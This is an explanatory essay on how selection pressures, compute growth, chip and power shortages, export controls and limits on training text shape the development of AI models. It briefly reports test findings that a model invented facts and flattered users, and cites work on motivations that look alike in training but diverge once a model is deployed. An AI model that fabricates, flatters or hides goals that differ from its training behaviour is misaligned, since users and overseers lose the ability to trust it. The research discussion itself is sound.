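# Selection pressures on AI systems and the pace of their change

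## What selection means for an AI system

A selection pressure on an AI system is anything that leads people or automatic procedures to keep, copy or build upon some versions of the system rather than others. Examples include test scores, customers' habits and the cost of running a model. The competing versions are called *variants*, and they may be two saved states of one training run, two sets of instructions for the same model, or two rival products. Developers make far more variants than they keep, and today's AI descends from the few they kept. Evolutionary biologists worked out the mathematics of selection decades ago, and some of them meant it to apply well outside biology. It applies fairly well to AI if one specifies in each case what varies, what passes from one version to the next, and what determines which versions are kept.

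### How developers make and replace a model

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them, that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. These numbers, called *weights*, start out random. In *pretraining*, the developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text in batches, and after each batch a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the true next word more probable. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model and its tests) for *Claude Fable 5* lists the training data as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic (machine-generated) data.

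A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions poorly. The developer then *fine-tunes* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a coding model whose reward is the number of software tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that grades answers. The second International AI Safety Report, as quoted in barnoldlaw's *AI Safety* (2026), attributes a growing share of recent improvement to techniques applied after pretraining.

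Before release, the developer tests the candidate, usually against its predecessor. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 invented facts and flattered users markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" answers, which discourage or moralise. The released product combines the weights with filters and a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as two products, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5, with extra safeguards, for everyone else. The parts around the weights are also the quickest to change. When tests showed that those weights gave worse answers to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic largely addressed the problem by editing the system prompt, and began work on fixing it in the training of later models. Eventually the developer stops serving the old model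 and uses its hardware for a successor, which may inherit code, data, tests and know-how, and sometimes weights.

### Three conditions at four levels

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ (variation); some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential propagation); and offspring resemble their parents in those rates (heredity). He argued that a population will change as long as all three hold. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could pass through culture as well as genes. Nor did he require scarcity. If two bacterial strains grow in a surplus of broth, the one that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population. The conditions can also hold for molecules. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which, in the presence of an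 inhibiting chemical, a mutant RNA doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. *Fitness* in this sense is the number of successors a variant leaves, or the share of later systems that derive from it, and is not a measure of quality.

Later philosophers tidied the conditions up, and two of the repairs matter for AI. What has to be heritable, according to Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, is the trait in question and not fitness itself, and the resemblance only has to exceed that between individuals picked at random. He also saw no need for variation to be random, or for the chooser to be anything other than a person. Engineers who change a model on purpose and keep the version they like therefore do not fall outside the theory, although Godfrey-Smith allowed that selection may explain less of the outcome when the variation is already well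 aimed. (Whether AI development as a whole deserves the name of natural selection is a matter of live dispute.)

*Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of the AI Safety Book textbook, says that AI development will probably meet all three conditions. That seems right, but the claim leaves out how different the process looks at different levels.

| Level | What varies | What carries traits forward | What makes some variants leave more behind |
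|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours within training | Attempts at a task, and the patterns of computation behind them | The updated weights | Reward |
| Candidate designs within a laboratory | Saved states of a run, data mixtures, architectures | Code, weights, data, written results | Test scores, cost, researchers' judgement |
| Products in a market | Models, prices, safeguards, system prompts | The developer's next version; rivals' imitations | Sales, use, investment |
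| Copies and derivatives in the world | Fine-tuned, merged or compressed models; prompts | Copied weights and text | Downloads and further adaptation |

In training, selection acts on what *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* calls cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that affect what it does. A robot's network might contain a circuit that makes grabbing more likely when litter is near. If grabbing litter earns reward, training gives that circuit more influence over behaviour, and the essay describes the pattern as "being selected". This is a loose use of the term, because the circuit has no offspring and nobody can count its copies. Reward affects patterns only through the behaviour they cause. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, stresses that different motivations can produce nearly identical behaviour in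 training but radically different results once the model is in use.

Much of the choosing inside a laboratory resembles picking a subset from a set, where the chosen items stay as they were. The population geneticist George Price distinguished this from Darwinian selection, where offspring are new things. *The Nature of Selection* (Price 1995), written around 1971, covers both with one definition: selection happens when the amount of each item that comes through is non-randomly related to some property of the item. A team that keeps one of ten saved states from a training run has selected in Price's sense. By Godfrey-Smith's standard it has only culled, and culling becomes evolution when the survivor is the starting point for the next round of variants.

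Price also had firms and products in mind, and *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) builds an account of social and economic selection on his definition. Heredity is weakest at this level. A product may keep its name while every weight in it changes, so anyone who speaks of a *lineage* (a system and everything derived from it) has to say what its members share. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a mathematical paper on how selection trades off an agent's objectives, uses the word for both the running copies of a model family and successive versions of an agent's configuration.

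The fourth level has the best records, because people who adapt open models often name the parent. The dataset behind *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) holds about 3.02 million of these parent-child links. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) drew family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct children had children of their own. Members of a family resembled one another more than random pairs did, which is heredity in Godfrey-Smith's comparative sense. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were on average more alike than parent and child, the reverse of what is expected in asexual organisms. Laufer and colleagues concluded that changes come fast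 and run in consistent directions, such as from multilingual support towards English only. They measured descriptive labels and documentation, so the finding concerns how people describe their models at least as much as how the models behave.

The drift towards English could have two causes. English-only models may attract more people to build on them, or people who adapt a model may tend to drop its other languages, whichever model they start from. Price's equation separates these two effects.

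### The Price equation

Give each variant a number *i*. Let qᵢ be its share of the population, wᵢ its fitness and zᵢ the value of some trait, with w̄ and z̄ for the population averages. After one round of copying, the descendants of variant *i* hold the share qᵢwᵢ/w̄. If they differ from their parent by Δzᵢ, the new average of the trait is

z̄′ = Σ (qᵢwᵢ/w̄)(zᵢ + Δzᵢ).

Subtract the old average, z̄ = Σ qᵢzᵢ, and collect the terms:

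Δz̄ = Σ qᵢ(wᵢ/w̄ − 1)zᵢ + Σ (qᵢwᵢ/w̄)Δzᵢ.

The first sum is the covariance of fitness and trait, divided by average fitness. The second is the average change between parent and copy, in which each parent counts in proportion to its fitness. So

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.

In words, the average moves because variants with more of the trait leave more successors (selection), and because successors differ from their parents (transmission).

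Three equally common variants of a chatbot might have fitness 1, 2 and 3 and give answers of 100, 200 and 600 words. The average length is 300 words and the average fitness is 2. After one round, the variants make up one sixth, one third and one half of the population, and the average length is 100/6 + 200/3 + 600/2, or about 383 words. The covariance between fitness and length is 166.7, and dividing it by the average fitness gives the same rise of about 83 words. If every copy's answers are also 20 words shorter than its parent's, the transmission term is −20 and the net rise is about 63 words. If only the copies of the variant with the longest answers shortened theirs by 20 words, the transmission term would be −10, because that variant supplies half the new population. For the variant with the shortest answers, it would be about −3. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus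 transmission and the levels of selection*, makes the same point: copying errors have very little effect when the parents reproduce little.

The derivation of the Price equation does not depend on genes. Price (1970) illustrated it with students on a course, where the covariance between IQ and passing gives the difference in average IQ between those who enter and those who finish. The equation holds for any population, but this generality also limits it. It divides a change into two parts after the fact and cannot predict future fitness.

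Separating the accounts takes a control group. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set twenty copies of one model to work on arithmetic, identical except for their system prompts. In one market wrong answers cost money, and in another every token (word fragment) of output did. Agents that went bankrupt were replaced by new ones, whose prompts the same model wrote by varying the prompt of a profitable survivor. A third, neutral condition had no money, and the experimenters removed two agents at random each round. Over 25 rounds, average output rose from 312 to 443 tokens in the market that punished errors and from 310 to 383 in the neutral condition. The increase in the first market could come from selection for showing one's working, or from rewriting that favoured more elaborate prompts. Neither the rise in the neutral condition nor the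 final gap between the two conditions was statistically significant over ten runs, so Pilgrim and colleagues did not attribute the increase to selection. Where each token cost money, output fell to 160, and selection is the only reasonable explanation for that fall.

### Fisher's theorem

Suppose copies match their parents exactly, and let the trait be fitness itself. The transmission term vanishes, the covariance of fitness with fitness is its variance, and the Price equation becomes

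Δw̄ = Var(w)/w̄.

This is a version of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. The fitness of the three chatbots has a variance of 2/3 at the start, and their average fitness rises from 2 to 2.33 in the first round. The gain shrinks to 0.24 in the second round and 0.15 in the third, because the fittest variant is crowding out the others, which reduces the variance. Without new variants, average fitness stops rising at 3.

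Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, showed that the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to selection, measured under the conditions just before the change. It therefore does not promise steady improvement, though people have often read it that way. Conditions shift after selection acts, partly because competitors have also changed, and Price thought average fitness about as likely to fall as to rise. For example, a chatbot that beats every rival in spring can lose its users by autumn without having become any worse. Faulty copying can also undo the gain from selection. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models AI systems that write their own successors and finds that fitness in the model need not increase without further assumptions.

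### Why gradient descent is something else

Gradient descent differs from selection because it adjusts a single set of weights rather than choosing among rival sets. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. To reach the same end by selection, a developer would make a thousand models with slightly different weights, test them and copy the best, without changing any individual model. Gradient descent takes far less computation where it can be used, because one calculation gives a direction for every weight at once. But it needs the error to change smoothly as the weights change, and there is no such smooth path between two architectures or two products. Reinforcement learning resembles selection in that the model produces varied attempts and reward favours some of them, but the result is still an adjustment to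 one set of weights.

The comparison persists because the mathematics really is shared. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both processes as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ,

where θ is the trait or weight that changes. The force f is the slope of performance. The metric M governs how far a given force moves each trait, b collects changes that come from elsewhere, such as momentum or biased copying, and ξ is noise. For a population under selection, M is the table of variances and covariances among the traits. For plain gradient descent it is a constant step size. As a population bunches ever more tightly around its average, the slopes across its members turn into the gradient at a point. Frank is explicit that this is a way of partitioning change and not an empirical hypothesis. It licenses borrowing the arithmetic, then, but a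 claim about extinction or competing lineages still needs an actual population.

### Pressure and constraint, direction and rate

Frank's equation also separates pressures from constraints, which discussions of AI progress often confuse. A pressure favours some variants over others and belongs to f. A constraint limits which variants can exist or how fast they can change, whatever anyone is selecting for, and many constraints appear in M. For the three chatbots, the selection term is the slope of fitness on length, multiplied by the variance in length and divided by average fitness. If each length moved halfway to 300 words while the slope and average fitness stayed the same, the variance would fall to a quarter, and the rise in average length would fall from 83 words to 21. If all three lengths were the same, customers' preference for long answers would have no effect until somebody built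 a variant that gave longer ones. The same fact can be both a constraint and a pressure. A shortage of chips limits the size of the models a laboratory can train, which is a constraint, and makes models that are cheap to run more attractive, which is a pressure.

The direction of change also depends on M, because traits can be linked. Price's example was a prospector who picks rocks for their visible gold and, where gold and silver occur together, brings home silver without looking for it. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, the market that charged for tokens put no price on accuracy, but accuracy still fell from 37 to 10 per cent because agents that wrote less also calculated worse (the correlation was 0.82 across all agents).

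The Price equation in its simple form does not include how long a change takes, so it cannot give a rate of change. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that each split into exactly two offspring, one type after a day and the other after two. Their fitness is equal when counted per parent, but the first type multiplies by 2 each day and the second by about 1.41, so the first soon makes up nearly the whole population. Developers who can train, test and replace a model in half the time a rival takes have the same kind of advantage, even if they improve the model no more at each step.

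## Chips, power and the growth of computing

How soon a laboratory can replace a model with a better one depends heavily on computing power. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and the largest runs now take hundreds of trillions of trillions of them. The supply of chips limits both the size of models and the number of experiments a developer can run before committing to a design. A design that suits the available kind of chip can also be trained more for the same money.

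### What ten times more compute buys

Developers follow pretraining by watching the *loss*: the average, over many texts, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. A perfect guesser would have a loss of zero. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that, with compute divided well between model size and data, the loss followed a power law:

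L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where C is the training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, which is about a million.

Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is their estimate of how unpredictable text is in itself, which no amount of compute removes. Training takes roughly 6ND operations. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.94. With ten times the compute, split evenly, a developer could afford 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as many tokens. The second term then falls from 0.083 to 0.056,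 the third from 0.163 to 0.118, and the loss to 1.86. The typical probability of the true next token (the geometric average) rises from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent. That is 4 per cent off the total loss, but 29 per cent off the part that training can remove.

The formula predicts loss rather than abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over a limited range, scaling laws have also been a good guide to how abilities improve with compute, though simple versions sometimes break down.

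Developers have used these curves to decide which models to build. The 2020 fits implied that a developer with ten times the compute should train a model with more than five times as many weights on less than twice as much text. DeepMind's Gopher fit this pattern, with 280 billion weights trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much compute and beat Gopher on most tests, which gave developers good reason to stop making models like Gopher. Because the curves are smooth, a laboratory can also test designs in small models, extrapolate the results, and drop many candidates before paying to train them at full size.

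### Where the growth comes from

Training compute is the product of the money spent on hardware, the operations per second that each dollar buys, and the seconds of training, so growth in these factors multiplies. Genewein and colleagues put growth at about 1.5-fold a year for compute per dollar and about 2.5-fold for spending. Together these give 3.75-fold annual growth, close to the fourfold they report for the largest training runs over the past decade. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the 3.75-fold growth.

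Longer training helps only up to a point. Suppose a laboratory must finish by a fixed date, and the computing speed it can buy grows 3.75-fold a year. If it starts later, it gets faster hardware but has less time to use it. The number of operations in a run of length T that ends on that date is proportional to T·e^(−gT), where g = ln 3.75, or 1.32 per year. This is largest when T = 1/g, which is about nine months. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues made the general argument in *The Longest Training Run* (2022). Better algorithms also reward waiting, which shortens the best length further. So a laboratory that stretches its runs from one month to nine gets a ninefold gain once, and then has to buy more or better chips.

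Current growth rates depend a good deal on what one counts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles data on 500 systems. The other estimates below come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, partly through its *Data Insights* and *AI data centers*.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | about 5× (90% interval 4–6×) | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
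| Performance of leading AI supercomputers | 2.5× | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× (about 6× in 2023) | since 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | year to mid-2026 | Epoch AI |
| Record computing power at one site | 3.3× | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Record electrical power at one site | 2.3× | since mid-2024 | Epoch AI |

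The sixfold growth of 2023 was a surge after ChatGPT and GPT-4, led by sales of Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI sees some sign of further slowing since 2024, but the slowing is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw arithmetic capacity (4.6-fold against 2.6-fold), largely because newer chips are better at running agents.

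Training compute can outgrow chip production for a while because the leading laboratories are taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total AI computing power tripled that year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, a 20 per cent share would pass 80 per cent within five years. Their computing power could then grow little faster than the world's chip supply.

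The largest sites now draw as much power as a city such as San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Each megawatt at the frontier does roughly 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, because the record for computing power has grown faster than the record for electricity.

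### Which limit binds first

In 2026 the tightest limit on the growth of computing is the supply of chips, particularly of the memory and packaging they require. Manufacturers make an AI chip by packaging logic, which does the arithmetic, together with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that supply data to the logic very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was scarce in late 2024 and early 2025, until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity, and memory then became scarce. In the second half of 2025 four American chip designers bought nearly all of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

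Logic chips used to be easier to get, because AI took only about 11 per cent of the most advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025 and chip designers could outbid phone makers for more. That changed when the main AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60 per cent of that process's output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. TSMC has to build new cleanroom space before it can install more machines, and Chiam and colleagues do not expect it to meet demand for two years. Taking wafers from phones would not solve the problem. A quarter of the smartphone allocation would make about 700,000 more Rubin chips, but only if memory makers could also supply the high-bandwidth memory for them, which uses about three times as much wafer per bit as ordinary memory.

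Cloud companies also told TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck and that they had begun planning their power supply five or six years earlier, according to remarks by Wei quoted in Stratechery. Customers who want TSMC to build more factories have a motive to say this, but the wafer counts support their claim.

Builders have so far managed to work around limits on power and construction time. Epoch AI finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. xAI installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi to power Colossus 2 quickly, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Power may become a tighter constraint later in the decade. Modern Power Systems reports a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, that a single leading training run could need more than 4 gigawatts by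 2030. The largest site Epoch now tracks is due to reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also names energy as a bottleneck that could plausibly slow progress before 2030.

Analysts disagree most about capital. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips, described capital rather than compute as the emerging bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's case to support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had annual revenue of less than $9 billion when it announced a $50 billion programme, and Epoch has traced nearly that much borrowing for it. The largest part, $34.5 billion, is for chips that Anthropic will lease. Broadcom, a supplier that gains from the sale, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of this. Investors lent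 the other $4.5 billion without that guarantee at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on most of the guaranteed debt.

Money was available, but much of it depended on an older company's credit, and the example is a favourable one because the borrower was growing fast. Epoch AI also found that the five largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Capital looks like the next limit after chips. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading laboratories can no longer take chips from others and still want fourfold growth, the industry's capital spending, already near $1 trillion a year, would have to more than double every year.

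### How hardware selects designs

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. The central ideas existed by the 1980s, but the networks needed enormous numbers of multiplications at once, and the processors of the time carried out instructions largely one after another. Graphics chips, built for video games, happened to be able to do many multiplications at once. Hooker recounts that a 2012 experiment in recognising cats used 16,000 ordinary processor cores, and that a year later researchers did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

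The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, suited the available chips better than its predecessors, recurrent networks. Recurrent networks read text word by word, and each step needed the result of the one before, so a passage of 1,000 words took 1,000 steps in sequence, however many processors were available. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, introduced the transformer, which compares all the words of a passage with one another at the same time, through large matrix multiplications. On long passages this takes more arithmetic, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, and it would be a disadvantage on a machine that did one operation at a time. But graphics chips do many operations at once, so the transformer let developers train on far more text. A recurrent design might have done as well on hardware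 made for it, but as Hooker argues, nobody has spent comparable sums finding out.

The advantage shrinks when a trained transformer generates text, because it produces one token at a time and the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory for each token. Nvidia's B300 performs up to 13.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second and reads 8 trillion bytes a second. A model with 100 billion four-bit weights takes up 50 billion bytes. Fetching them takes about 6 milliseconds, and the roughly 200 billion operations for one token take about 0.015 milliseconds, so the chip spends some 400 times as long fetching as calculating. When the chip serves many users at once, it can use each fetch of the weights for all of them, but it must also keep a separate record of each conversation. Long agent sessions fill its memory with these records, as SemiAnalysis describes, and operators have to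 move some of them to slower storage.

Memory constraints therefore favour designs that training cost alone would not. *Mixture-of-experts* models divide many of their weights into blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. Other designs compress the record of the conversation or the weights. TrendForce (2026) describes growing interest in 1.58-bit weights, which can take only three values. Scarce compute also affects products. An interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes limits on subscribers' use, automatic routing of easy questions to cheaper models, and Anthropic's decision to make the smaller Sonnet model a default. As a result, a slightly worse model that is much cheaper to run can answer more questions than a better one.

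### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. This comes close to a natural experiment, with American laboratories as a rough control group. Nvidia at first sold weakened versions of its chips to China. According to Epoch AI, the American government banned two of them, the A800 and H800, in October 2023, and a third, the H20, in April 2025.

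The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, gives the clearest example of chips shaping a model's design. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which matched the H100 in arithmetic but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at less than half the speed. Its engineers limited each token to experts on at most four machines and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. By the 6ND rule, training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 150 times as many, though Grok 4 was a later and stronger model.

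Scarcity did not produce all of this. Google researchers published large mixture-of-experts models in 2020 and 2021, before the controls, and developers everywhere have reason to use such designs because they lower the cost of running a model. The four-machine limit is better evidence of scarcity's influence, since it compensates for a weakness of the particular chip that DeepSeek was allowed to buy.

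Chinese chips have changed as well. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it is short of high-bandwidth memory. For its Ascend 950, Huawei shrank each logic die (the silicon that does the calculations) from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably because its Chinese manufacturer has more trouble with defects. If there were on average one randomly placed defect per five square centimetres, about 26 per cent of the larger dies would have no defects, compared with 45 per cent of the smaller ones. Huawei also made a version with slower, more plentiful memory for processing prompts, where bandwidth matters less, and saved the scarce high-bandwidth memory for generating responses. To make up for weak chips, it links 384 of them into one fast system, while Nvidia links 72.

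These adaptations recover only part of the loss. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, costs $6.4 billion and draws 170 megawatts. Colossus 2 has the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, costs $35.8 billion and draws 946 megawatts. Per unit of computing power, the Chinese site needs about two and a half times as much money and electricity.

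Chinese chips also have unstable and poorly documented programming tools, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the plausibility of that claim as an open question.

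Any effect of the controls on how often Chinese laboratories release models is harder to detect. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 seven months later, both under the controls, and V3's training took only about eight weeks of chip time. A chip shortage would slow the experiments before such a training run and the service to customers after it at least as much as the run itself. The distance of Chinese models from the frontier is easier to measure. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber abilities in October 2026, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

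That lag is short for so large a gap in hardware, but it does not show the full effect of the controls, because they have not fully cut off supply. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled foreign wafers and memory, and the laboratories kept some access to Western chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants the controls kept, calculates that exports of three million Nvidia H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers can also learn from their rivals' published methods and model outputs without manufacturing chips.

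## Training data and what models inherit from each other

A laboratory short of chips can still train on text written by a rival's model. Models can therefore inherit traits from each other through training data, even if they share no weights. Training data is also a constraint, because people have written a limited amount of text.

### The stock of human text

Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, model size and training text grow in equal proportion, so when training compute grows fivefold a year, text should grow about 2.2-fold (√5). Training sets have grown somewhat faster. Bengio and colleagues put the average at 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI puts it at 3.7-fold for language models. GPT-3 was trained on about 370 billion tokens in 2020, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024.

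The supply of human text probably grows by less than 10 per cent a year. The usual estimate of its size comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022, revised 2024). They start from the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they get a raw stock of about 510 trillion tokens. Much of this is junk, and they judge that developers can use 10 to 40 per cent of the deduplicated text without making models much worse. Developers can also train on the same text several times. With both adjustments, they put the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

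In their first version, in 2022, they counted only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and forecast that developers would use it up by 2024. They later raised the estimate fivefold because carefully filtered web pages proved better for training models than collections of books and papers, and training on the same text repeatedly multiplied it by another two to five. They now expect developers to use up the text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, with a training run of 5 × 10^28 operations, about a hundred times the size of Grok 4's.

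Commercial pressure could bring the date forward. A small model trained on a lot of text costs less to run than a large model of similar quality, so developers often "overtrain" models, training them on more text per weight than is optimal under the scaling law. If they overtrain fivefold, the forecast moves to 2027.

### Making the text go further

Published training-set sizes have recently stopped growing at their old rate of 3.7-fold a year. Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in April 2025, and at that rate the largest sets would have passed 150 trillion by June 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from that month, reports a little over 32 trillion, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion for a mid-sized model. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but this is so far above Epoch's other entries that it may include repeated or machine-written text. The leading American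 laboratories rarely publish the size of their training sets, so the pause may not extend to them.

The easiest way to stretch a fixed supply of training text is to repeat it. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit fell quickly (cited in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026). Repetition also leads the model to memorise the text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) counters this with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, at 30 times the usual strength. It also averages the predictions of several separately trained models. Together these methods match the baseline with 5.17 times less data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds a training task in which the model sees text with random gaps, and reports a gain equivalent to having about 1.3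 times as much unique text.

These experiments are small. The fivefold saving comes from a training set of 200 million tokens, less than a hundred-thousandth the size of Qwen3's, although the fitted curves suggest that it persists in larger ones. According to *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), the best recipes may also need more sequential training steps than any deadline allows, and adding chips does not fully solve this.

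Licences give developers some text that the open web lacks. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook and the messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but rival companies control them and the users never agreed to have their text used for training. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying people to write is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

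Models write much more cheaply than people do. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Model-written text used for training, called *synthetic data*, has been most useful in mathematics, programming and games, where a developer can check the output and discard the mistakes. Reinforcement learning goes further by training a model on its own attempts. Laboratories have moved a good deal of effort to reinforcement learning, which reduces their need for new human text but makes models depend more on other models.

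### Distillation

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The developer collects prompts for the target skill, runs the teacher on them and discards bad answers. Fine-tuning then raises the probability that the student assigns to each token the teacher wrote. This requires only the teacher's text, so teacher and student can come from different companies and have different architectures.

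*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes an ordinary case, in which researchers training models to operate a computer through typed commands chose DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher because it did well on a test of this skill. They then removed prompts that overlapped with the test, answers that revealed the teacher's identity, and answers containing Chinese characters. Without the last two filters, the students could have picked up the teacher's name and language habits along with its skill. In this way, a model that scores well on a popular test can have many descendants that contain none of its weights.

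Another version of distillation trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for the next word. If the teacher gives "cat" a 60 per cent chance and "dog" 30 per cent, the student learns from both figures, whereas a written answer would contain only one of the two words. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) note in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that developers commonly make small models from large ones this way. The method requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a company has for its own models and for open ones.

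### Model collapse

Models also learn from one another without anyone planning it. People publish answers, articles and code that a model wrote, crawlers copy the pages, and the pages that pass the filters enter the training data of later models.

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues ran this loop without fresh human text. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement corpus, fine-tuned the next model on that corpus, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes this process, known as *model collapse*, as a gradual loss of information about the real data.

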